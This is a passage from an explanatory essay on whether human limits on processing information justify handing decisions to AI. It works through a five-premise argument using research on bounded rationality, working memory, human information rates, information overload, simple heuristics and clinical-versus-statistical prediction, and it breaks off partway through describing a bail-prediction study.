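# When human cognitive limits justify delegating decisions to AI

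## What does the argument for handing decisions to machines claim?

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting its output settle a case without a person deciding it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that algorithms now play a part in decisions such as hiring, lending, education and criminal sentencing, sometimes informing a person's decision and sometimes replacing it. A common argument for delegation is that modern decisions involve more information than any person can take in, but computers can take it in, so computers should decide. Others have accepted the same human limits but concluded that computers should help people think.

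Suppose a doctor has to decide whether an elderly patient with an irregular heartbeat should start on a blood thinner. The drug lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. The patient's record spans decades and several hospitals, and the medical literature on the question is far longer than she could read before the appointment ends. A program that could read all of it might be used in three ways. Under *decision support*, it gives her information, analysis or a recommendation, and she still decides. Under *selective automation*, it decides by itself whether to prescribe the drug in some cases and passes the rest to her. Under *full automation*, it decides every case.

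Decision support formally involves no delegation, but Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that it begins to function as "delegated judgement" once a system routinely gives busy managers a proposed action with a plausible rationale. A doctor who approves forty recommendations in a row without looking at the patients has delegated those decisions, even if she formally signs off on each one.

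### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Good decisions need more information than people can process.
2. Machines can process that information.
3. Machines therefore decide better than people.
4. A person given the machine's help would do worse than the machine alone.
5. Handing over the decision loses nothing of comparable value.

So the machine should decide.

The popular version consists of premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion. Some advocates add premise 3. Solove and Matsumi quote Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor, who wrote in 2021 that machine-learning tools able to process "vast quantities of data" often predict better than people do. Two other premises remain unstated.

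Premises 1 and 2 imply only that the program can take in more of the record than the doctor can. It might still decide worse, because the record may omit something the patient mentioned on the way out, or because the program's makers may have trained it to prevent strokes when this patient fears bleeding more. Even if the program decides better than the unaided doctor, the two together might do better still if she catches some of its mistakes. Premise 4 rules that out, although if her time is expensive, it would be enough for the program alone to do as well as the two together. Finally, the program could make the best choice by every medical measure and the hospital could still lose something else, such as a person who answers for the choice or doctors who still know how to make it. Premise 5 is that such losses are small compared with the gain.

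Premises 3 to 5 make a case for delegation even without premises 1 and 2. For example, a machine might decide better because it is consistent, not because it reads more. But that argument would not depend on the limits of human information processing, so relieving those limits with better tools would not answer it. An argument *from* cognitive limits needs all five premises. It may succeed for some cases and fail for others, which is the reason to consider selective automation.

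Park's account of why organisations adopt AI illustrates how much premises 1 and 2 support by themselves. Drawing on several theories about scarce managerial attention and search, Park observes that these constraints "can be relieved by delegating cognitive work to an external system". The system can sort incoming cases, propose options, summarise long material, and let managers test a plan with what-if questions. A manager can still make the decision in each case. The facts about human limits therefore support using AI to assist managers at least as well as they support delegating decisions to it.

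### What Simon, Licklider and Engelbart made of the same limits

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, based his theory of choice on people's limited time, knowledge and computing power. Economists had assumed that people can work out the consequences of every option and rank them all. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replied that there was no evidence that people do this, or could, when choices are complex. In his alternative, *bounded rationality*, people settle for an option that is good enough. A house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable needs to know only whether an offer reaches that price. A chess player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations, although eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup>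 legal ones.

This bears directly on premise 1, because a choice can come with far more information than anyone could process and still not require most of it. If the first page of the record shows a recent bleed in the brain, the doctor may not need the rest. Simon did not claim that such shortcuts find the best move, though, and how far they fall short of it depends on the game.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon listed other ways to make an intractable decision tractable: replacing an abstract goal with a measurable subgoal, or dividing the work among specialists. He saw firms and governments as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". A hospital, with its cardiologists, guidelines and referrals, is another example. It is therefore seldom fair to compare a program with one unaided person.

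Simon thought computers were limited too. He noted that anyone who builds a decision program must choose between an optimal answer to a simplified problem and a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one. He had helped devise a rule for scheduling factory production when demand is uncertain, a problem whose exact solution often could not be found in practice. By assuming that every cost follows a quadratic curve, he and his colleagues reduced the problem to a linear rule that needed only expected sales, not the rest of the probability distribution. The rule was optimal for the simplified problem but at best satisfactory for a real factory. Computers are far more powerful now, but a program's answer is still only as good as the objective and data its makers chose, so processing more information does not guarantee better decisions.

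By 1971 Simon's emphasis had moved to attention. In a talk excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he said that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up its recipients' time. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces his example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind when a lot was happening in the world. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the people reading the dispatches, including the minister, could keep up. Simon wanted systems that take in more information than they put out. He thought designers should first ask of such a system "how much information it will allow to be withheld" from everyone else, a line quoted in *Information and Attention*.

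That gives a machine plenty of work and leaves the decision with a manager, but it is a less clean alternative to delegation than it looks. A program that condenses the patient's record leaves out the parts it classes as unimportant, and the doctor cannot overrule an omission she never sees. Caulfield also reports a related worry from Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel. Deutsch argued that people interpret new information against what they remember, so discarding too much history makes their abstractions meaningless, and that organisations need some redundancy so that important information is not lost at a single bottleneck.

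Simon did not defend human judgment against machines. In a lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), he and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Bounded rationality explains why people need help but leaves open who should make the final decision.

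In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960), a psychologist who had turned to computing, argued for a partnership between people and computers. He thought people were held back mostly by the chores that come before thinking. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He once spent several hours converting six experiments on speech intelligibility into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. So he proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers search, calculate, plot and simulate. People would also handle very unlikely situations when they arose, since the combined probability of many unlikely events is often too large to neglect.

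Licklider regarded this partnership as temporary. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". His case for keeping people involved in decisions therefore depends on what the computers of 1960 could not do, and it weakens as machines become able to do those things.

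In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart doubted that the human limit was fixed. He wrote that a culture extends people's inborn abilities through artifacts, language, methodology (the procedures by which people organise their work) and training. What someone can comprehend depends on all four, so a new tool together with new methods for using it changes the limit. He pictured an architect working at a large screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the computer redraws it from any angle, fetches catalogue data, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart acknowledged that the scene was fiction, and it is weak evidence, but it shows a gap in premise 1, which doesn't account for the tools people have.

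Both men compared the assisted person with the unassisted one. Premise 4 depends on a comparison they did not make, between the assisted person and the machine working alone. In the early 1960s, a machine alone could hardly match an assisted person outside a few narrow tasks.

### Better than the person, or better than the machine?

*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy*, sometimes called complementarity, means that a person with AI does better than either one alone. Suppose the doctor gets 80 of 100 blood-thinner decisions right by herself, the program gets 88 right by itself, and the doctor with the program's advice gets 85. There is augmentation because the advice helps her get five more decisions right, but no synergy because the hospital would get three more right by using the program alone.

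Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, measure synergy by subtracting the better of the two solo scores from the pair's score, then dividing by that better score. For the doctor this gives (85 − 88)/88, or about −3.4%; if she and the program had got 91 right together, it would be +3.4%. In their computer simulations, none of the baseline set-ups produced a positive number, even when they switched off all loss of human skill. They got one only after adding a term that let the person's retained ability contribute to the joint output. The simulations involved no human subjects, and the result depends on how they built the model, so it is no evidence for premise 4. The model does show that keeping a person involved can't improve accuracy unless what the person knows can change the answer.

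Two kinds of mistake explain the doctor's score of 85. *Overreliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose she corrects three of the program's twelve errors, accepts the other nine, and overrules six of its 88 right answers. Since each decision is a yes or a no, her score is 88 + 3 − 6 = 85. The doctor and program together beat the program alone only when she corrects more errors than she introduces. She could score 88 by accepting every answer, but then all twelve errors would remain and her review would have no effect.

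To do better than that, she has to know when to trust the program. This depends partly on its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If the program marks 50 recommendations as 90% certain and 45 prove right, she can rely on its stated confidence. If only 35 prove right, it is overconfident, and she will follow it too often. But calibration alone is not enough. A program whose recommendations are right 60% of the time could attach "60%" to every one of them and be perfectly calibrated, and she still could not tell the good ones from the bad.

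### "Awful humans" and "better together"

Solove and Matsumi name two arguments that they think strongly influence law and policy. The *Awful Human Argument* holds that people decide badly and machines decide better. This is premise 3, but here it rests on the broader claim that people are biased, slow, impulsive and inconsistent, not just short of processing capacity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they quote, stresses that algorithms can eliminate "noise", the unwanted variability by which two judges might give different sentences in similar cases.

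The *Better Together Argument* holds that people decide better with machines than without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned this way in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. The defendant had objected to his judge's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, partly because its estimate rested on statistics about other people. The court answered that the program merely gave the judge "more complete information". In the terms above, this is a claim of augmentation, and it is compatible with premise 4.

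Solove and Matsumi's case against the Awful Human Argument covers only decisions about people. They point out that a prison sentence has no correct length, so there is nothing to score a machine's choice against. An algorithm can estimate the risk of reoffending but not how much that risk should count. Even the estimate is hard to make, because what happens to someone in prison and after release affects whether they reoffend. They also fear that whatever is easy to measure will crowd out what is not. They see some virtue in human inconsistency, because a biased algorithm applies its bias to everybody, at a scale no single judge could match.

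The point about sentencing holds however capable machines become, because better forecasts will not settle disagreements about what punishment is for. Solove and Matsumi's claims about what machines cannot do are weaker. They argue that good decisions about people draw on emotion, which algorithms lack, citing the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions involve an awareness of value. But they do not compare actual decisions made with and without emotion. On bias, they quote opponents, including Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and Sandra González-Bailón, who argue that badly designed algorithms can worsen old inequalities, while well-designed ones can reduce the harm that unaided people do.

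Later work gives some support to their worry about rigidity. Park tested language models on 20 two-option management scenarios, varying the context in ways that could justify a different answer. One test compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The tuned version was much less able to shift its recommendation when the context changed. In separate ranking tasks, the tuning also changed which stakeholders the model put first. A company that delegates to such a model therefore takes on trade-offs that the vendor chose, which is a drawback to weigh against premise 5. Park argues that better prompting cannot fully undo these trade-offs.

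Solove and Matsumi's case against the Better Together Argument relies on studies of people using algorithms. People readily defer to automated output and overlook its errors, and when they depart from it, they often make the result less accurate. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave participants in an experiment the warnings about COMPAS's limitations that the Wisconsin court had required, and found "no significant effect" on their decisions. Judges also face institutional pressure to follow the score, since they will have to justify departing from it.

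These findings can also support delegation. If people use machine advice badly, that supports premise 4, and anyone who trusts the machine will conclude that it should decide alone. Solove and Matsumi avoid that conclusion because they also doubt that machines make better decisions about people, and they insist that something is lost when machines make them. Where a decision has a checkable answer and little else is at stake, their evidence about human oversight would tend to favour delegation.

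The five premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 depends on how much information a person can use in a decision before more of it stops helping. Testing premises 2 and 3 requires comparing people and machines on the same cases. Testing premise 4 requires finding out whether a person advised by AI does better than the AI alone. The answer may vary with how well anyone can sort cases between person and AI, whether people can supervise a machine that is usually right, and how much human judgment improves with better tools. Premise 5 depends on how delegation affects human skill, and on whether people should keep some decisions even if a machine decides them better.

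## How much information can a person use in a decision?

The first premise is that good decisions need more information than people can process. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how much information people can process, and they have found severe limits. There is much weaker evidence that good decisions need more information than those limits allow.

### Seven items, or four

The early experimenters measured information in bits, a unit from Claude Shannon's information theory. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Each doubling of the options adds another bit, so choosing one of eight takes three bits. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) used this unit to compare experiments in which people had to identify a stimulus with nothing to compare it against. When listeners had to identify tones by number, they never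 confused two or three tones but often confused five or more. However many tones were added, the listeners' answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six pitches apart. That limit applies to things that differ in a single respect. When tones varied in six respects at once, listeners could tell about 150 apart.

Short-term memory has a different limit, which Miller concluded was a roughly fixed number of "chunks", or familiar units, however much information each contains. People could repeat back about nine binary digits or about five short English words, even though each word, drawn from a list of 1,000, carried about ten times as much information as a digit. The psychologist Sidney Smith used chunking to remember more digits. He practised translating groups of binary digits into ordinary ones, so that 101 000 100 111 001 110 became 5 0 4 7 1 6. This reduced 18 digits,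 far more than any of his subjects could recall after one presentation, to six. With larger groups, he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" rather than a constant of the mind. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates his estimate with the string 911 007 101 123, whose twelve digits form four meaningful groups. The same paper notes that the number of items people can hold depends on the material: about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work by Chen and Cowan in which recall dropped to about three chunks when people could not rehearse silently.

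The doctor deciding about the blood thinner can take into account much more over twenty minutes than the four chunks she can hold in mind at one moment. One chunk can combine several facts. A stroke-risk score, for example, adds up points for age, past strokes, high blood pressure, diabetes and a few other things, so she only has to remember one number. She can also write things down.

### Ten bits per second

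In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction times rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of choices (Lam and Zénon, 2021, *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*). This relation, Hick's law, implies that people process information at a constant rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second to the reaction time. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for a dozen activities and concluded that the information rate of human behaviour in general is about 10 bits per second.

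Their method starts from the different things a person might do in the next second. If action *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the uncertainty about what the person will do, or entropy, is

H(A) = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

and the information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting it removes random variation, such as typing errors. For someone who makes no errors it is zero.

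A fast typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Shannon estimated that it carries only about one bit per character. So the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text, and they slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Meister explained the rate of 10 bits per second to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, as a choice among about 1,000 strings of letters that the typist might produce in the next second, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

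The limit does not seem to come from slow fingers, because rates are also low for tasks that require only perception or memory. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, which gives 65/5.5, or 11.8 bits per second, for perception alone. The rate is 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 18 for memorising a shuffled deck of cards, and 28 to 45 for reading. The senses take in far more. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye about 1.6 billion, so Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million to one.

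The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the calculation leaves out the unconscious control of standing and walking, although he found the case for conscious tasks convincing (New York Times, 2024). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, observes that the method counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key harder, for example, adds nothing to the count because the text stays the same. Jiang also thinks it is an open empirical question whether people have a faster stream of inner plans that never shows up in behaviour.

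The rate may not be constant either. Lam and Zénon had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick, and counted only the information people used to correct for movements they had not predicted. This came to about 1 bit per second when the target was easy to predict and about 12 when it was hard. People apparently put in effort where it improves their performance, so a low rate can mean that the task required little. The estimate of sensory input is just as uncertain. *The restless brain* puts the signal leaving the eye at about a million bits per second and conscious awareness at 100 or less, which could reduce the ratio to about ten thousand to one.

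Even so, nobody in this dispute thinks people consciously handle millions of bits per second. The larger problem is that the figure has little to do with how well people decide. The doctor's choice whether to prescribe carries at most one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. Information theory measures how many alternatives a message rules out, not how much they matter or how wisely someone chose. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Shannon was uneasy about loose applications of his theory, which deals with whole sets of possible messages, while the study of thought is usually about a particular message.

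Zheng and Meister nonetheless infer quality from speed. They write that machines will excel at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years", and they look forward to roads built for faster drivers. Speed plausibly matters a great deal in traffic, but the doctor can't use it to find out which risk her patient fears more.

### Does extra information make decisions worse?

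Theorists of *information overload* think that information beyond what a person can use can make their decisions worse, rather than simply being ignored. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which the relation between information and accuracy is an inverted U, so more information helps up to a threshold and then does harm. Voinea, Vică and colleagues (2020) say in *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* that overloaded people tend to keep whatever suits their existing views or whatever they read first, and have trouble finding the parts that matter.

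Much of the early evidence came from studies of shopping. *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby, Speller and Berning, 1974) tested 192 housewives, varying the number of brands and the amount of information about each. It reported that the results "tend to confirm" that consumers can use only a finite amount of information. *More Information Is Better* (Russo, 1974) re-evaluated an earlier experiment by Jacoby's group and reached the opposite conclusion. Jacoby published a reply in 1975.

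Chance makes it hard to interpret experiments that vary the number of brands people choose from. Someone who picks at random will find the best of four brands 25% of the time but the best of sixteen only about 6% of the time. Scores may therefore fall as the number of brands rises only because there are more wrong answers. Varying the number of facts about each brand is a fairer test, although extra facts can change which brand counts as best.

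In a later experiment, Naresh Malhotra found overload when people had 10 or more alternatives, or information on 15 or more attributes, and different measures gave similar results. In *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984), Jacoby concluded that experimenters can overload shoppers, but shoppers rarely overload themselves because they stop looking well before that point. A related claim, that too many options make people less satisfied or less likely to choose anything, has weaker support. According to Greenbook, a market-research trade site, Peter Todd and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in 2010 and found that the effects were often small or nonexistent.

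Overload does occur when someone else controls the flow of information. A doctor whose records system shows her thirty alerts is closer to Malhotra's subjects than to a shopper who can stop reading labels. The remedy is to send her fewer alerts, which doesn't require taking the decision away from her.

### When ignoring information improves prediction

Voinea and colleagues connect overload with the "less-is-more" effects that the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton describe. In these effects, extra information or calculation beyond a certain point makes judgments less accurate, even if it takes no time or effort. Unlike overload, which comes from the limits of human minds, less-is-more effects can occur even in a computer with ample memory and speed.

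Gigerenzer's best-known example is a rule called take-the-best, which he and Daniel Goldstein presented in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). Suppose someone has to say whether Dortmund or Erfurt has more inhabitants. They go through a list of clues, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first one that separates the two cities. With a shortened version of the original list, it works like this:

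1. Is either city the national capital? Neither is, so they go on.
2. Does either have a football team in the top league? Dortmund does and Erfurt does not, so they stop and answer Dortmund.

That answer is correct, though they never consider that Erfurt is a state capital, which would have pointed the other way. The rule can also be wrong, as when it picks Leverkusen over the much larger Dresden because of football. In the original data, the football clue pointed to the larger city in 87% of the pairs where only one city had a team.

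*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, which gives every clue a weight and adds them up, on 20 problems ranging from city populations to school dropout rates. On the data used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%, even though take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per comparison and regression used 7.7.

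The explanation is a trade-off between *bias* and *variance*. Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, over many possible samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. For a numerical prediction,

expected squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Suppose a simple method has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and a flexible method has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Leaving out noise, their errors (squared bias plus variance) are 10 and 17, so the simple method is more accurate. With four times as much data, each variance might fall to a quarter of its value. The errors would then be 9.25 and 5, and the flexible method would be more accurate.

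Ignoring information therefore helps most when past cases are few or noisy, when the clues largely repeat one another, or when one clue outweighs all the others combined. It can also help when the world changes, because finely tuned weights go out of date. A hospital with 200 past cases might do well with a short checklist, while one with two million could gain from a model that uses the whole record. Even with little data, discarding clues may go too far. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found that methods that used all the clues but gave less weight to the apparent differences between them could beat both take-the-best and ordinary regression.

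People also don't automatically ignore the information they should. Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks (2010), in *I like what I know*, tested a related rule, that people choose a brand they recognise regardless of what else they know about it. Recognition strongly influenced their participants, but so did additional information about the recognised brands. The research on simple rules shows that a good decision can need little information, but it doesn't show that people usually pick the right information to use.

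Some decisions depend on a great deal of information, but no single person needs to have all of it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin is lost, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin, and most of them never learn why the price rose. Each contributes local knowledge, such as which of its products could be made without tin, and the price carries just enough information to coordinate them.

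Hayek's argument against central economic planning also bears on premise 2. He thought much of this local knowledge could never reach a central authority in statistical form, so a faster planner would still lack it. That is less true now that phones, sensors and payment systems record so much of what people do, but a manufacturer's hunch about which customers would accept a substitute may still be unrecorded. Prices also do little to help a doctor decide about one patient, so she depends on other ways of sharing knowledge, such as guidelines and a phone call to a cardiologist.

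### Volume, speed and complexity

"Too much information" can mean too much to read, too little time to react, or too many things to consider together, and each problem needs a different remedy.

How much a person can read is easy to calculate. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) gives the example of someone who reads two books a week for 70 years and finishes 7,280. At 40 characters a second, the doctor would need more than ten hours to read the patient's record if it runs to 500 pages of 3,000 characters each. But she mostly needs to find the few pages that matter, and search, summaries and colleagues can help with that, much as Simon proposed.

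Delegation is harder to judge when no page of a patient's record matters much but thousands of small signs each shift the odds slightly. A short summary would lose those signs, but a statistical model could combine them into one estimate of the patient's stroke risk. The doctor could then weigh that estimate against what the patient wants. Even then, the amount of information is a reason to delegate the estimate, and the decision too only if the doctor has nothing useful to add.

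Speed is a different problem, because information can't help a person who has no time to react to it. Better connections between people and computers may not change this much. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already handle. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agreed in a Scientific American interview that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Only a machine can make a decision that has to happen within a few milliseconds.

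A decision is more complex when more of its considerations depend on one another. The doctor might have only six facts, but the right dose could depend on how kidney function, age and another drug interact. People seem to work through such problems one step at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves in sequence, and nobody knows why the brain can't examine many at once. People can use diagrams, calculators and simulations to do some of the steps outside their heads.

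Making information easier to find does not solve this problem. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot built on a language model, then set them three tasks that each required combining more information than the last. The chatbot reduced their mental workload overall and made the less demanding tasks quicker, but both advantages shrank as the tasks grew more complex. Neither tool made people consistently more accurate. One experiment with two tools can't show how much better tools would achieve, but it suggests that finding facts and combining them are separate difficulties.

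### Deciding the rule instead of the case

People can't screen every card payment for fraud. Suppose a bank handles ten million payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Even if the bank could afford to hire them, customers would have to wait at the till during each check. So a program scores each payment and refuses those above a threshold.

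People can still decide where to put the threshold when they delegate the individual cases. Suppose 10,000 of the day's payments are fraudulent. A strict threshold would stop 8,000 of them but also refuse 40,000 honest payments. A lenient one would stop 6,000 and refuse 12,000. The strict threshold would therefore stop 2,000 more frauds but refuse 28,000 more honest payments, or 14 for each additional fraud stopped. The bank's managers can discuss whether that is worth it using only these few numbers, and they can take a week to decide.

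How much control this gives them depends on how well they understand the rule. With a trained model, staff choose the data, the objective and the threshold, but they don't write the scoring formula, which may be too complicated for anyone to follow. They can check its results, for example by counting how often it refuses honest customers in each neighbourhood, but they will only find the problems they think to look for. People are also poor at staying vigilant for long periods, so having someone watch the flagged payments all day is not an easy fix.

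Content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, involves similar numbers, but its rules are harder to apply. A program enforcing a ban on threats has to judge whether "I'll kill you" is a joke between friends playing a game. The people who wrote the rule may never have considered such a case, so their choice of rule determines less of what happens than it does for card payments. But a doubtful post can often wait an hour for a person to look at it.

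Sometimes a decision has to be fast only because people have chosen a short deadline. A bank that must approve a coffee purchase within a second could still hold an unusually large transfer until the next morning, and stock exchanges halt trading after steep falls to give people time to think. Human slowness is a weak reason to delegate when a delay would do little harm. If a delay would defeat the purpose of the decision, premise 1 holds and some automatic rule has to settle the case. That rule could be as crude as refusing every payment over $500, so the need for speed does not show that a sophisticated program would decide well. For decisions that allow more time, the limits on human processing show that people need help, but whether to replace them depends on whether machines decide better.

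## When do machines decide better than people?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early studies that tested formulas against experts on questions such as who would break parole or do well in training. The formula almost always did at least as well as the expert. These studies bear on premise 3, that machines decide better than people, because the formula and the expert worked separately.

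In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies that compared clinical with mechanical prediction. Clinical prediction means that someone thinks a case over, perhaps with colleagues, while mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to combine the facts. The mechanical method was more accurate than the clinicians in 64 studies, about as accurate in another 64, and less accurate in eight. Those eight had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that the clinicians often had.

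*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions about human health and behaviour were on average about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas often only matched the experts, but they seldom did worse. Equal accuracy may be enough reason for a hospital or parole board to use a formula, since applying one costs almost nothing.

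### Why crude formulas beat experts

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even a crude formula can predict better than people. Dawes's psychology department at the University of Oregon had rated 111 of its graduate students some time after admitting them. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students. A formula fitted to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38 on new cases. When Dawes instead put the three numbers on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48.

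He found the same pattern elsewhere. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and what actually happened.

| Prediction | People | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
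| The same grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

To build the imitating formula, researchers found the weights that best reproduced a person's own predictions, then used those weights in place of the person. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also generated 10,000 random-weight formulas for each task. They chose each clue's weight at random but fixed its direction, so that higher grades always counted in a student's favour.

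Random weights can work this well because different weightings of the same clues tend to produce similar scores. For example, if two unrelated clues, X and Y, each have a variance of 1, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Fitted weights should do better still, but estimating them takes data. Dawes's rule of thumb was that they need 15 or 20 past cases per clue to beat equal weights.

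Critics often replied that the researchers had picked poor experts. Dawes answered that only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the first study beat a formula with equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula. In another study, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 44.4 firms correctly. Classifying the firms only by their ratio of assets to liabilities got 48 right, and only nine officers did better.

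Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, though it depended on the doctors to identify those features.

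### Consistency and noise

*Noise*, the unwanted variability that Sunstein says algorithms can eliminate, may lead two doctors to give one patient different stroke risks, or one doctor to give different answers on Monday and Friday. It plays the part of variance in the earlier formula for prediction error, where "noise" meant randomness in the outcome instead. Leaving out that randomness, and measuring noise by the standard deviation of the judgments,

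average squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + noise<sup>2</sup>

Suppose a patient's true risk of a stroke is 6% a year, and a doctor estimates it at 3% half the time and 9% the other half. Her estimates are right on average, so her bias is zero, but her noise is 3 percentage points and her average squared error is 9. A formula that always gives 8% has a bias of 2 points and no noise, so its squared error is only 4. The formula is more accurate by this measure, even though its estimate is always too high.

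This explains how a formula that imitates someone can outperform them. It uses the same facts and weights them in roughly the same way, but tiredness and the memory of the previous case can't affect it. The share of the gap this explains varies. At Illinois, imitation alone raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.50, more than halfway to what equal weights achieved. With the Oregon faculty ratings, it raised the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.25, and random weights did much better, so the committee had apparently weighted the facts badly as well.

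None of this advantage came from handling more information. The admissions formula used only three numbers, and a clerk could have applied it by hand. The early research therefore supports premise 3 for many predictions, but it does not support the link between premise 3 and the volume of information. People could also reduce noise without a machine, since averaging the independent judgments of four equally noisy doctors would cut the noise in half, though at four times the cost.

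### The bail study

Modern programs can learn from far more cases than Dawes's formulas did. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested one on bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The judge's main task was therefore to predict what a defendant would do if released, which makes bail unusually suitable for comparing judges with a program.

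The team had records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained a program to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The program builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before.

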